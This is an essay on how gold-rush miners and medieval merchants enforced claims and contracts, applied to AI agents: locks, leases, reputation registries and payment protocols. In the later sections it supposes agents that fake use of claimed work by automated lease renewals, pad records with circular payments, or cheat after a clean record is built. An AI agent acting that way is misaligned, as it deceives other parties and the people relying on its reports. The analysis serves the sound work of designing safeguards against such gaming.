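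The theory also implies smaller claims on richer ground. If one bar holds twice as much gold per square foot as another, a claim half the size is worth as much, and anything larger will attract rivals. The first codes, on rich surface diggings, allowed claims of roughly 10 to 15 feet square. By 1857, when the best ground was gone, some miners allowed themselves 100 yards square. Umbeck would expect this, but by then miners also had sluices and could wash far more dirt in a day, which might have led to larger claims anyway.

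The theory can survive its critics' point that Americans hardly ever fought one another over claims, because men who can foresee the result of a fight have no need to have one. McDowell's stronger objection is that most miners carried guns, and a man who starts a gunfight risks his life, a risk he cannot weigh against four hours of digging. An economist could assign a value to that risk, but then almost any size of claim would fit some value, and the theory would no longer predict very much. McDowell also notes that two-thirds of the codes Umbeck used dated from after the rush. Force decided the outcome most plainly where the sides were unequal, as when American miners drove out Mexicans, Chinese and Native Americans.

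### Fairness, custom and other gold rushes

Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions in the California Gold Fields*, explain the mining codes by shared ideas rather than force. Most American miners already believed in equality, respect for property and reward in proportion to work. These ideas served as Schelling points, as "I was here first" did, and miners were willing to defend rules that agreed with them. The miners themselves said that the claim system gave every man an equal chance and kept a few capitalists from taking over the diggings. Shared ideas would also explain why a newcomer accepted a code he had not voted for.

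McDowell replies that fairness is too vague to determine which rule people adopt. People in the eastern states also thought ordinary ownership was fair, and it let a man buy as much land as he could afford and leave it idle. Someone who believes in reward for work could defend either system. In her view the custom came first, developing hole by hole in 1848, and later meetings only made it exact. They replaced the hole with a claim of fixed size, the reasonable absence with a five-day limit, and the shovel that marked a claim with stakes.

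Petch's sale of a hole for $150 supports her view. Umbeck found no contract from 1848 that gave anyone the exclusive right to a piece of gold ground, and he dates property from the contracts of 1849. But he also argues that miners must have had real rights by then because nobody pays for a claim that others will ignore, and by that test Petch's hole was already property when he sold it.

The custom may have been less spontaneous than McDowell suggests. Clay and Wright quote two lawyers of the 1860s, Henry Halleck and Gregory Yale, who recognised the mining law of Spain and Mexico in the codes. Under that law, a man gained title to a mine by discovering it and kept his title by working it. Mexicans seldom led the camp meetings, but they knew more about mining than most of the newcomers. American miners may have copied Mexican practice and so brought back part of the law that Mason had abolished.

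Imitation cannot easily explain the gold rushes of the late twentieth century, which McDowell compares with California's. The anthropologist David Cleary spent two years in the mid-1980s among gold miners in the Brazilian Amazon. Their claims were about five metres square, or ten for a miner with a motor pump, and a miner who stopped working his claim could lose it. The discoverer of a new site, called the *dono da fofoca* ("owner of the rush"), at first gave out the claims and took about 10% of what they produced. As the crowd grew, the latest arrivals refused to pay and soon nobody paid, much as had happened to Sutter in 1848.

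At Mount Kare in Papua New Guinea, about 8,000 people were digging within five months of the news of gold in 1988. Few of them had much previous experience with a market economy. They worked in holes six to ten feet square. In northern Benin, whoever opened a shaft kept it only while he was mining there.

McDowell concludes that the geology of surface gold produces the claim system and that culture matters little. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because she counts Australia and Canada as borrowers from California and acknowledges that scholars have studied very few of the hundreds of rushes in the past century. Some details also seem to vary with culture. Only the Americans wrote codes. In Benin, arbitrators might tell a man who struck gold in an abandoned shaft to compensate the person who had first dug it, which Californians never did.

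Her cases do all involve a crowd that nobody can keep out. In Indonesia, 68,000 people were digging for themselves on mining companies' land in 2001, and one company, Aurora Gold, left with a loss of $42 million. A crowd like that is unlikely to respect any rule that leaves the latest arrivals with nothing.

### Rules for a race

Clay and Wright begin with miners' daily work. Most ground was poor, and a miner usually dug just long enough to find that out before looking elsewhere for one of the few rich deposits. Miners were racing each other to those deposits, and a man who held a claim one week might need somebody else's the next. He therefore had reason to want rules that gave claim holders only limited protection. Miners without claims could also vote at the meetings, and they were unlikely to support a code that let the first arrivals keep the whole district.

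Clay and Wright read the codes as rules for the turnover of claims. The code that miners adopted for Poverty Hill and two neighbouring camps in September 1851 had nine articles. Two limited the size of claims, two limited their number, one specified how to mark them, and two required the miner to be on the claim and working whenever there was water. Only the other two gave him any latitude. Miners most often acquired a claim by jumping one that had lapsed.

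A camp could tighten its rules for claim holders within a year. In December 1850 the miners of Gold Mountain let holders leave their claims unworked and without tools until April. Their revised code required each man to record his claim by October 1851 or lose it, and to drive a stake of specified dimensions into the middle of it. McCurdy's *Stephen J. Field and Public Land Law Development in California, 1850-1866* (1976) traces the limits in the codes to early prospectors who had tried to hold enormous tracts and rent them out.

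Kimbrough tested this reasoning in a simulation in which simple programs searched a grid for a resource. Each had fixed rules on whether to invade another's claim, defend its own or help a neighbour, and the more successful kinds multiplied. Claims became less secure when the resource was scarce or when a few places held most of it, as in California. The programs rarely helped defend another's claim. The simulation confirms that a race can produce insecure property, but it cannot show that miners wrote their codes for that reason.

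Accounts differ on how insecure the claims were. Clay and Wright write of "chronic insecurity and litigation", while McDowell describes a much calmer situation in *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* (2004). Each miner expected other holders to stand up for their rights under the local code, so he left them alone. When two men disagreed, they went to arbitrators, and the loser accepted the decision without anyone having to enforce it. Umbeck adds that miners paid thousands of dollars for some claims and spent hundreds of thousands on ditches and sluices, which they would not have done if any passer-by could take the claims.

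Both accounts can be right if the security of a claim depended on the miner being there. A man at work in his hole could count on keeping it, but if he left to try another ravine, the same code might give it to someone else. Clay and Wright therefore explain the work rule best, since neither Umbeck's model of fighting nor general ideas of fairness require one. Umbeck better explains who could change an existing code, because the latecomers at the river bar won by their numbers.

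### Why river companies went to court

Some of the best gold lay under running water. To reach it, miners formed joint-stock companies to dam and divert the river. These companies produced a great deal of litigation, while the holders of small claims mostly settled disputes among themselves. McDowell attributes the difference to the length of the projects, the money at stake and the number of people each project affected.

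Two men who disagreed about the edge of a fifteen-foot claim could measure it. The loser had perhaps wasted three days, worth $18 at the $6 a day that hired miners earned in the early 1850s, and he could start again nearby. A company of thirty men that worked on a dam for 100 days before seeing any gold would have put in $18,000 of labor at the same wage, and it could not move the dam. It would be worth paying for a lawsuit to protect that investment, though not to recover $18.

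The dam also changed the river for everyone above and below it. If it flooded the upstream company's diggings, both companies might be working within their boundaries, so a rule about boundaries and work could not settle the dispute. They needed rules about water, which only three of the 52 early codes had.

### Locks and leases among AI agents

A lock in software works like a shovel left in a hole to mark a mining claim. When several programs share a file or a machine, one of them can place a lock on it, which is a record that it is in use. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used locks early in 2026 to divide work among sixteen AI agents. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. The compiler was about 100,000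 lines long and cost just under $20,000 to produce.

The agents chose their own tasks, with no manager to assign them. An agent that wanted to write the part for "if" statements, for example, claimed it by creating a text file, called a lock, named after that task in a shared folder. The agents exchanged their work through git, a program that tracks changes to files. If two tried to claim the same task, git accepted the first file and forced the second agent to choose another task. When an agent finished, it combined its work with the others' and deleted its lock.

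UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides on the experiment, describes a simpler method for agents on one computer. Each agent tries to create a folder named after the task, and the computer lets only one succeed, even if they try at the same instant. Either method settles who came first, which miners could not always do.

Carlini's agents had the first half of the miners' rule, that a visible sign protects a claim. He describes no equivalent of the second half, a time limit after which a claim lapses. He once saw an agent shut itself down by accident. If that happened while an agent held a lock, the task would stay claimed until somebody removed the lock file. Carlini owned the whole project and could remove it himself, but agents working for rival companies might not agree on who should.

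A lease is a lock that expires after a set time unless the holder renews it. Suppose agents from six companies are cleaning up a shared database, earning a fee for each section they finish, and each agent claims a section on a ten-minute lease. Agent A claims section 7 at 9:00, renews at 9:08 and crashes at 9:10. Its lease expires at 9:18 and agent B takes over, so the section has waited eight minutes. With a plain lock, which doesn't expire, it might have waited until the next morning.

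Suppose instead that A has only lost its connection from 9:10 to 9:25. It gets no notice that B now holds section 7, so it keeps working on its own copy and tries to save it over B's when the connection returns. The database can prevent this by numbering the leases. If A had lease 41 and B has lease 42, the database rejects A's work because its lease is older, and A is in the position of a miner who returns from buying flour to find another man working his claim.

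The length of the lease involves the same compromise as the miners' five days. With a one-minute lease, a crashed agent would hold up a section for at most a minute, but an honest agent would lose its section whenever the network failed for two minutes.

Locks and leases also work only when agents can do the tasks separately, and the river companies ended up in court because of the same weakness. Carlini's agents made good progress while they had hundreds of unrelated faults to fix. Then they tried to compile the Linux operating system, which was in effect a single task. Every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents did no better than one.

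Carlini solved the problem with an existing compiler, GCC, while miners had no comparable way to divide up a river. He had GCC translate most of Linux and left a random selection of files to the new compiler, so that each agent found different faults. Even then, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together.

### How an agent could feign use

Carlini's sixteen agents were all working on one project for one principal, and none of them gained by keeping a task from another. Miners did gain by excluding one another, and the agents in the database example would too. Among rivals, a use-it-or-lose-it rule depends on three conditions: others can see whether the holder is using the claim, they can check this with little effort, and the claimants are roughly equal.

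Anyone walking past a mining claim could see whether someone was digging, but a renewal message shows only that a program is still running. An agent could claim the forty best-paid sections, work on one, and easily renew the other thirty-nine every nine minutes with a few lines of code.

Miners also faked use, though it took more trouble. McDowell describes companies that took out extra claims for members who did not exist, dug on one claim at a time, and could always say the missing men were running errands. The miners of Warren Hill responded by making a company swear that its absent partners were real. They also required witnesses to the price when a claim was sold, because friends were using sham sales to get around the limit on claims. At Serra Pelada in Brazil, where government geologists allowed one claim per person, buyers got around the limit by leaving the seller with 1% and keeping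 his name on the title.

A registry of agents could make faking harder by demanding proof of progress. UT Austin recommends that each agent hand in a receipt showing that its work has passed a set of tests, which a program can check in seconds. The registry might then renew a lease only if the agent hands in a new receipt. But Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents solved the wrong problem. An agent that wanted to keep a section could also split its work into tiny pieces and hand in one every nine minutes. And an honest agent stuck on a hard problem, like a miner waiting for rain, would have nothing to hand in.

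Charging rent would avoid the question of what counts as work. At one cent a minute per section, forty sections would cost $24 an hour whether or not the agent worked on them. But an agent with a rich principal could afford to hold more idle sections than the others. Many camps limited each man to one claim to prevent that kind of accumulation.

Agents are least likely to meet the condition of equality. Miners could all dig about as much as one another, and guns made them about equally dangerous. But an agent that checks for lapsed leases a thousand times a second could take each one before a slower agent has looked. A principal with a thousand copies of an agent could also outvote everyone else in the software equivalent of a miners' meeting, so the registry would have to allocate votes and leases, like places in a queue, by principal rather than by agent.

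## Remembering who cheated: merchant courts and reputation

The owner of a mining claim could find a claim jumper at the site, but a merchant who sold cloth shorter than promised at a fair might be several days' ride away before the buyer measured it. The buyer could warn others, but this helped only if the warning reached the people the seller met next and they would turn down a profitable deal with a man who had done them no harm. A reputation mechanism is any arrangement that passes on records of past conduct so that cheats lose future trade.

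The best-known account of how a merchant court could work without a state is a mathematical model in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990). The medieval fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, inspired the model. Historians have since rejected much of what the paper says about the fairs, but the mathematics does not depend on that history.

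### News without a court

Merchants in the model face the same choice as traders A and B in the payoff table. If both trade honestly, each gets 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. In this example, α is 2 and β is 1.

A merchant also cares about later trades, though less than about today's. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of 1 unit to be earned in the next trade. It is close to 1 for someone who trades often and close to 0 for someone who hardly ever does. If δ is 0.9, a merchant who expects to earn 1 in every later trade values all of them together at 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., or 9. Cheating gains him 1 now, but he loses the 9 if he is then excluded from trade for good.

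A merchant can be deterred from cheating even if he never meets his victim again. Suppose that every merchant somehow knows how his partner behaved last time. Milgrom and colleagues consider a rule under which merchants deal honestly, except that they cheat anyone who broke the rule in his previous trade. The offender regains his good standing by dealing honestly while he is cheated. He gained 1 by cheating, but in the next trade he gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2, which is worth 1.8 today. A merchant who deals honestly with an offender has broken the rule himself, so his own next partner cheats him. The rule keeps everyone honest if δ is at least as large as both β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β). With these payoffs, both thresholds are one half.

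In the model, merchants walk in two endless lines that pass each other in opposite directions. Each trades once with everyone he passes, and nobody he has dealt with can ever influence anyone he will deal with. Without news of past trades, nothing he does today affects what happens to him tomorrow, so every merchant cheats every time.

### The judge's book

Telling everyone everything would restore honest trade, but at great expense. Milgrom and colleagues add a judge instead, who keeps a book and has no power to make anyone pay. Each trade then has six steps:

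1. Each merchant may pay a fee, Q, to ask whether his partner has an unpaid judgment in the book. Both of them learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. They trade, and each deals honestly or cheats.
3. A merchant who asked in step 1 may complain to the judge, at a cost of C.
4. If an honest merchant complains of a cheat, the judge orders the cheat to pay him J. The model assumes that the judge always finds out the truth.
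5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which may be more than J, because moving wealth over a distance can waste some of it.
6. The judge writes any unpaid judgment in the book, where it stays.

Merchants deal honestly if both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise they cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade.

To see whether anyone would break these rules, let the query cost 0.1, a complaint 0.5 and the judgment 1.5, with nothing wasted in payment. It is easiest to start from the end. A cheat who refuses to pay saves 1.5 but loses all his later trade, which brings 0.9 each time after the fee and is worth 8.1 today, so he pays. A victim who expects this will spend 0.5 on a complaint to recover 1.5. A merchant who expects his victim to complain gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 from cheating and 1 from honesty, so he is honest. In general, the arrangement holds if and only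 if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The left side is the value of staying in the market, 8.1 in the example. The right side is the larger of two amounts: the gain from cheating, here 1, and the cost to the cheat of paying a judgment equal to the victim's cost of complaining, here 0.5. Any judgment between 1 and 8.1 therefore deters cheating. If the judgment were below 1, the cheat would still profit after paying it. If it were above 8.1, he would refuse to pay, and his victim, foreseeing this, would not complain to the judge.

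The fee in step 1 is harder to explain. If the system works, nobody has an unpaid judgment and the judge gives the same answer every time, so a merchant who pays 0.1 to ask learns nothing new. His checking helps deter people from cheating others, but he would rather leave that to someone else, just as each man in Johnson County would rather have stayed at home while his neighbours marched. In the model, he pays because the query also protects his own trade. Unless he has asked, he cannot complain if his partner cheats him. His partner knows whether he asked and cheats him if he did not, so skipping the query would save him 0.1 but lose him a trade worth 1.

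Each merchant ends up with 1 − Q per trade. Nobody pays for a complaint or a judgment, because the threat of them is enough to deter cheating. This makes the system look cheaper than a real one would be, since real merchants honestly disagree about things like whether cloth is damp, and judges make mistakes.

The system can still survive bad conditions. In the harshest case that Milgrom and colleagues list, cheating brings 7, a query takes a third of the profit from honest trade, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost on the way. With δ at 0.9, honest trade survives, just. (The paper gives the judgment in this case as 6, but that must be what it costs the cheat, since the left side of the condition is also about 6. The victim receives 3, enough to cover his complaint.)

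### A judge who takes bribes

A judge whose reports can ruin a merchant may use them to extort bribes. Unless a merchant with a clean record pays him, he might threaten to report that the merchant has an unpaid judgment. Milgrom and colleagues show that the merchant can have good reason to refuse, even if the judge is sure to carry out the threat and nobody else will ever learn that he made it.

Everything depends on what the merchant expects afterwards. He believes that if he pays once, the judge will come back each time and take whatever he could have earned. His future in the market is then worth nothing, and the best he can do is to pay the bribe, cheat today's partner and leave with 1.9 less the bribe. If he refuses, he misses one trade and keeps a future worth 8.1. The judge who threatened him has lost a fee and gained nothing. Refusal is the better choice as long as

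α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ),

which comes to 8.2 in the example, well above the 2 that cheating brings.

Bribes from the guilty are harder to deter. A merchant with an unpaid judgment could make 1.9 by cheating one more partner who trusts him, so he can offer the judge a share for hiding the entry. Both would gain at a stranger's expense. Milgrom and colleagues thought this was the hardest kind of corruption to deter, and they did not solve it.

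### A cheat with a new name

The judge's book lists merchants by name, and the model assumes that they cannot change their names. Suppose a merchant can pay a fee, k, to return under a new name at the next trade. Cheating gains him 1 today. The fee is due one trade later, so it costs him 0.9k in today's terms. It deters him only if 0.9k is more than 1, which means k must be above about 1.11. If a new name costs 0.5, he can keep cheating and changing his name, gaining 1 and losing 0.45 each time.

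Judgments also work less well when new names are cheap. A cheat won't pay a judgment that costs him more than starting over under a new name, so the largest judgment he will pay falls from 8.1 to 0.9k, where k is the price of a name. The smallest judgment that deters him is still 1. If a name costs 2, the judge can set any judgment between 1 and 1.8. If a name costs 1, the cheat will pay at most 0.9, which is too little to deter him.

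The economist Eric Friedman and the information scientist Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) summarizes their model as one in which a player can either show his whole record or erase it and start again. Friedman and Resnick found that a large community can still cooperate if established members treat newcomers badly at first. What newcomers lose during this period is another form of k. With the numbers above, a newcomer would have to make two trades without gain, because losing a single gain of 1 falls short of 1.11.

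An honest newcomer pays the same dues as a returning cheat, because nobody can tell them apart. An entry fee has a similar drawback, since a fee of 1.11 would keep out anyone who wanted to make a single honest trade worth 1.

### Who judged at the Champagne fairs

Six fairs a year rotated among four towns in Champagne. From about 1180 until the 1290s, merchants came from all over western Europe, mainly to exchange Flemish and French cloth for spices and luxuries from the south. Milgrom and colleagues wrote that merchants of this period developed "their own private code of laws" without the help of a state. They conceded that their model did not match the fairs exactly, because merchants there did not have to check with anyone before a deal. The fairs controlled who came in, so a merchant could assume that anyone he met there had paid any judgments he owed.

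Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the historical evidence and found no private judges. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts. From the 1170s they also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate a debtor's goods, fine him or imprison him. Merchants could appeal the wardens' decisions to the count's high court and later to the Parlement in Paris.

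Foreign merchants could also take a case to the mayor's court or to a church court. At Provins, one of the four towns, the charter of 1252 put the mayor's lodge beside that of the count's officer, so a merchant with a complaint could easily choose between the two. For the first seven days of the autumn fair, a local priory had sole jurisdiction there, and its court was so popular that it sat until midnight on the last night. These courts were funded partly by fees, and Edwards and Ogilvie think that competition for cases made them fairer.

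A debtor who had left Champagne was harder to reach. From about 1260, the wardens wrote to the authorities wherever he was. If at least three letters got no result, they could threaten to ban all of those authorities' merchants from the fairs. In about 1299, they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided that he owed nothing, so the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London. Such threats often failed. The Florentine authorities once replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt, and merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban.

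Edwards and Ogilvie found no case before 1260 in which the wardens used a ban to enforce a merchant's contract, although the fairs had by then flourished for eighty years. They suggest that debtors paid because a man who defaulted and left could never safely return, since the courts would seize him, and most merchants would lose more by staying away than they owed. This is the model's comparison between 1 now and 9 later, with the risk of arrest in place of the judge's book. If they are right, the wish to keep trading did help to keep merchants honest at Champagne, but it worked through public courts. This is an inference, and no merchant's letter confirms it.

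The fairs also show what happens when a judge starts extorting merchants. Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285. In 1291 the king arrested Italian merchants in France and released them for large payments, and he or his successors made them pay again in 1292, 1295, 1297, 1303 and 1311. The merchants in the model refuse the first demand because they expect more to follow. The Italians could not easily refuse from prison, but they could move. In 1295 a group of them offered the count of Flanders money for permission to set up in Ghent. In 1297 royal officials seized the goods of the Flemish merchants too. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9.

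### Greif's coalitions and communities

The economist Avner Greif offered two other medieval examples of enforcement by merchants. One was the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean and whose letters survived in a synagogue in old Cairo. They relied on overseas agents to sell their goods, and an agent could easily keep the money. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Greif argued that the traders hired only one another and all shunned any agent who had cheated one of them. In about 1055 they accused Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, of embezzling a trader's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the victim.

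Edwards and Ogilvie disputed this in a separate article of 2012. They argued that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition acting collectively, and that the traders took disputes over agents to court. Greif replied the same year that many of the court cases they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and that the law played only a marginal part in keeping agents honest. The disagreement was partly about what a few letters would have to contain to show collective punishment. A letter in which three merchants drop a dishonest agent is good evidence that news of his dishonesty spread and cost him business. It is much weaker evidence that a rule required every member of the coalition to drop him, and the same merchants might also have sued him.

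Greif's other example, which he applied to the Champagne fairs, was what he called the community responsibility system. A merchant cheated by a foreigner went to his own town's court. If the foreigner's town would not make the cheat pay, the court seized the goods of anyone from that town. Merchants therefore had reason to make their own courts punish local cheats. Greif believed that the authorities at the fairs had given up jurisdiction over visitors and left them to the laws of their communities.

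Edwards and Ogilvie show that this was mostly untrue. For about sixty years every visiting merchant was subject to the local courts. In 1245 the count exempted some Italian and Provençal merchants from his wardens' jurisdiction and put them directly under his own. Their communities began to appoint consuls at about the same time, but the consuls could judge only disputes among their own people. The Flemish, who brought much of the cloth, never had a community court there. The wardens also threatened to ban Londoners over a debt that a Florentine owed, so they were punishing a court that had failed to act, not the debtor's community.

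### Was there a law merchant?

Writers on private order often go further than Milgrom and colleagues and describe a law merchant, or *lex mercatoria*, that covered all of Europe. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, separates three claims in this account: that merchants had the same law everywhere, that it was independent of other authorities, and that it grew out of custom. Scholars have argued about this account for at least 120 years.

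The legal historian Emily Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, rejects the story that medieval merchants shared a single law. The phrase "law merchant" first appeared in England in the late thirteenth century, where it mostly meant quicker procedure in the courts of fairs and ports, which local people could use too. The idea of one law for all merchants came from seventeenth-century English writers who were arguing over which courts should hear commercial cases. Customs varied from port to port. Under most maritime codes, a merchant owed freight after a shipwreck only on the goods that were saved. But under one rule in Lübeck he owed half the freight on those goods, and under another he owed all of it. The court in Danzig ruled inconsistently.

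Merchants also used public courts. Sachs (2012), in *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair*, found that traders often sued in the ordinary local courts of the fairs, which kept formal procedures and traditional methods of proof. Kadens argued in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (2004) that merchants' customs might have failed without public police power behind them.

She does find narrower private courts. Some Flemish guilds barred their members from using the English fair courts and made them take disputes to a judge the guild had elected. The members of such a guild knew one another and would return to the same town after the fair. They had little need of a judge's book to find out who was honest, so their courts are not evidence that such a book works among strangers.

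The most direct reply in defence of the law merchant, *One More Time With Feeling*, rejects the charge that it is a myth, but mainly by pointing to its role in modern commercial disputes, which does not change what the medieval records show. The better defence of Milgrom and colleagues is that their model needs none of the three claims Dyble lists. The judge may apply any law, local or universal, as long as merchants know roughly what counts as cheating. Milgrom and colleagues say he could even be a public official. Their proof does require that he cannot seize anything, and it shows that a list of unpaid judgments can then be enough to keep strangers honest. Evidence from the fairs cannot confirm this, because the judges there could seize a great deal.

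*On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) models how courts and reputation affect each other when news of cheating is more likely to reach people close to the victim in place, trade or culture. In the model, adding the threat of a boycott to a court makes more trades safe than the court could alone. But adding a court weakens the boycott, because people whom the court protects will deal with a known cheat they would otherwise have refused.

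### What a record of AI agents would contain

AI agents that pay with x402 already leave a public record on the blockchain. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, compares such ledgers with the judge's book and finds them excessive. A trader does not need his partner's full history if he can learn whether the partner has left a judgment unpaid.

The ledger also does not show whether a seller delivered anything, so a seller who cheats every customer has the same entries as an honest one until the customers stop coming. Somebody would still have to decide who cheated, and Almendares notes that this requires a degree of centralisation that may not suit the aims of some blockchain projects.

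A long list of payments is also easy to fake, because an operator can pay itself. Ling and colleagues found such circular payments, and anyone who ranks sellers in 2026 by the number of payments received is counting them as payments from customers.

The judge's book can't be padded this way because it lists only unpaid judgments, and a merchant cannot improve on having none. But a newcomer then looks as good as someone who has traded honestly for years, so a cheat loses nothing by changing his name. He would lose something if the record listed good deeds, but a principal with two agents can fake those. Unless a registry ties each agent to an identified principal, agents can get new names for very little, probably much less than the 1.11 in the example.

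### Erasing the bad entries

Instead of changing their names, some online sellers get complaints removed by offering unhappy customers gift cards or threatening to sue them. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, cites a study of eBay in which 99.3% of reviews were positive although a large fraction of customers were dissatisfied. Sellers did not necessarily erase the missing complaints, because many unhappy customers never write a review.

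Pei's 2024 model shows how erasing records can undermine cooperation. Players trade with a new partner each time, and after each trade a player may delete the record of his own conduct. His next partner sees the records that remain but not how many trades he has made. Pei proves that players who stay in the market long enough almost never cooperate.

This is because a player who cheats and deletes the entry is no worse off than before, so only the promise of a better record can persuade him to be honest. With the earlier payoffs and δ at 0.9, being honest lowers his payoff today by 1, so it must raise the value of his future by at least 1.11. That value can't be less than 0 or more than 20, which is what he would get by cheating an honest partner every time. It can therefore rise by 1.11 at most eighteen times, and a player who lasts for a thousand trades would be honest in no more than eighteen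 of them.

The result is weaker for agents that trade thousands of times a day, because they hardly discount the next trade. If δ is 0.999, the limit is nearly 2,000 honest trades instead of eighteen, so an agent would have to last far longer before the limit mattered. Pei also shows that players with medium lifespans can sometimes cooperate, though in an odd way. Players who have never been honest deal honestly with those who have, and this allows them to cheat everybody from then on. Even this requires that honesty lower a player's payoff by less when the partner cheats. In the payoffs used here, honesty lowers it by 1 in either case, and Pei proves that there is then no honest trade in any equilibrium that would survive small private differences in what players want.

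In his 2023 model, Pei assumes that most sellers are honest. Honest sellers always supply good quality and never delete reviews, while the rest do whatever is most profitable, and deleting a bad review costs less than supplying good quality. Customers cannot learn much from the absence of complaints, so they look at how many good reviews a seller has. Honest sellers who stay in business for years collect so many that anyone with a short record looks suspicious, including a new seller who means to be honest. A convincing record takes so long to build that the prospect of having one is worth little to a new seller. Pei finds that even a small share of opportunistic sellers is enough to cause this.

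Both models assume that buyers cannot see how many trades a seller has made. A payment ledger could make that number visible. If a seller's wallet has received 1,000 payments but shows 40 reviews, all excellent, a buyer can ask about the other 960. The seller could hide the gap by splitting sales among many wallets, but each wallet would then have a shorter record.

### Accidents, updates and the sale of a good name

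Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that breaks a contract by accident should go on a permanent blacklist. Suppose network outages make honest agents fail to deliver in 1% of trades. If a single failure excludes an agent permanently, about 63% of honest agents will be gone after a hundred trades. Permanent exclusion is also a much larger penalty than is needed to deter cheating. With δ at 0.9, an agent that misses two trades loses 1.71, which is already more than the 1 it gains by cheating.

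Longer bans make sense if most cheating goes unnoticed. When only one cheat in five is recorded, exclusion must last for eight trades to deter cheating. When fewer than one in nine is recorded, even a permanent ban is not enough. The judge's book deals with accidents differently, by clearing an agent's record once it pays what it owes. Almendares points out that merchants in the model never clear their records this way because none of them cheats, but agents that fail by accident would do so often.

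Erasing records can have other benefits. Hadfield and Koh cite work suggesting that permanent records may lead buyers to concentrate on a few agents with long, favourable histories, so that good newcomers never get a chance. They also note that some erasure may make buyers better off. Pei's results suggest that agents should not choose which of their own records to delete, because they will keep the praise. A registry that deletes every entry after a year would treat all agents alike.

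Another difficulty is that a principal can change an agent's model or instructions overnight. Other traders use the agent's record to predict what it will do, and a record earned with an old model is weak evidence about the new one. But the record also deters the principal, who stands to lose it, and for that purpose it should survive any change of model. If every update cleared the record, a principal could escape a judgment and get what amounts to a new name by rewriting one line of instructions. But if the record carried over in full, the principal could build a good one with a careful model and then switch to a model that cheats.

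A registry could keep unpaid judgments on a principal's record through every change, but give good entries less weight after an update. Honest principals would then lose standing each time they improved an agent, and might put off fixing a fault.

Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of letting agents buy and sell their records. An agent about to leave the market has no later trades to lose, so it gains by cheating its last partner. If its principal can sell the record for more than 1, he has a reason to keep it clean to the end. But a cheat may outbid an honest buyer for the record. If nobody will deal with an unknown agent, the record is worth 10 to an honest buyer, who earns 1 in every trade from then on. A cheat who expects to take 2 from each of ten trusting partners before anyone catches him could pay 13.

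## Making agents keep their contracts: escrow, code and arbitration

When a seller's track record offers too little assurance, buyers can protect themselves within a single trade by holding back payment or agreeing in advance on who will settle disputes. Several organisations have built or proposed tools for this, and a hypothetical purchase shows how they fit together.

A travel company wants the opening hours of 10,000 restaurants. Its agent buys them from a data company's agent for $500, or 5 cents a restaurant. The file has 10,000 rows, but 3,000 have no opening hours. Both companies are American and have never dealt with each other.

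### Did the buyer's agent have authority?

Before selling anything, the data company wants to know that the travel company will honour the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses digital documents called mandates for this. An intent mandate records what the principal wants, a cart mandate lists a particular purchase, and a payment mandate authorises the money.

Software can instantly check a signature and a spending limit. If the travel company allowed up to $600 for restaurant data, the order passes. But if the mandate specifies only "restaurant data", the software can't detect that the company needed opening hours and had no use for addresses.

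PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether anyone validly granted that permission or who is legally responsible. For example, an intern with access to a company's signing key could produce a correctly signed mandate for a purchase that the directors had forbidden.

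### Proving what the seller promised

The travel company complains about the 3,000 blanks, and the data company replies that it never promised hours for every restaurant. If people had negotiated this sale, they would probably have emails to look at, but the two agents may have kept different records or none at all.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes an open standard for keeping such a record. The association, a non-profit that settles disputes outside the courts, launched it on 24 June 2026 with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company. Google, IBM and the stablecoin company Circle are among the founding contributors.

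Under the Legal Context Protocol, a seller posts a small file at a standard address on its website, with a link to its terms. The buyer's agent downloads the terms and calculates their fingerprint, a long number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. For payments over x402, the seller includes its own fingerprint of the terms in the payment request. If the two fingerprints match, the agent saves the terms and pays, and the fingerprint goes into the payment record.

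Suppose the seller promised hours for "all 10,000 restaurants" but later produces a version of the terms with "at least 7,000". The second version has a different fingerprint, so the buyer can show that it was not the one in force. Convincing forgeries are now easy to make. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, Bridget McCormack, who then headed the association, says fake documents worry her more than fake videos because almost every dispute depends on some document.

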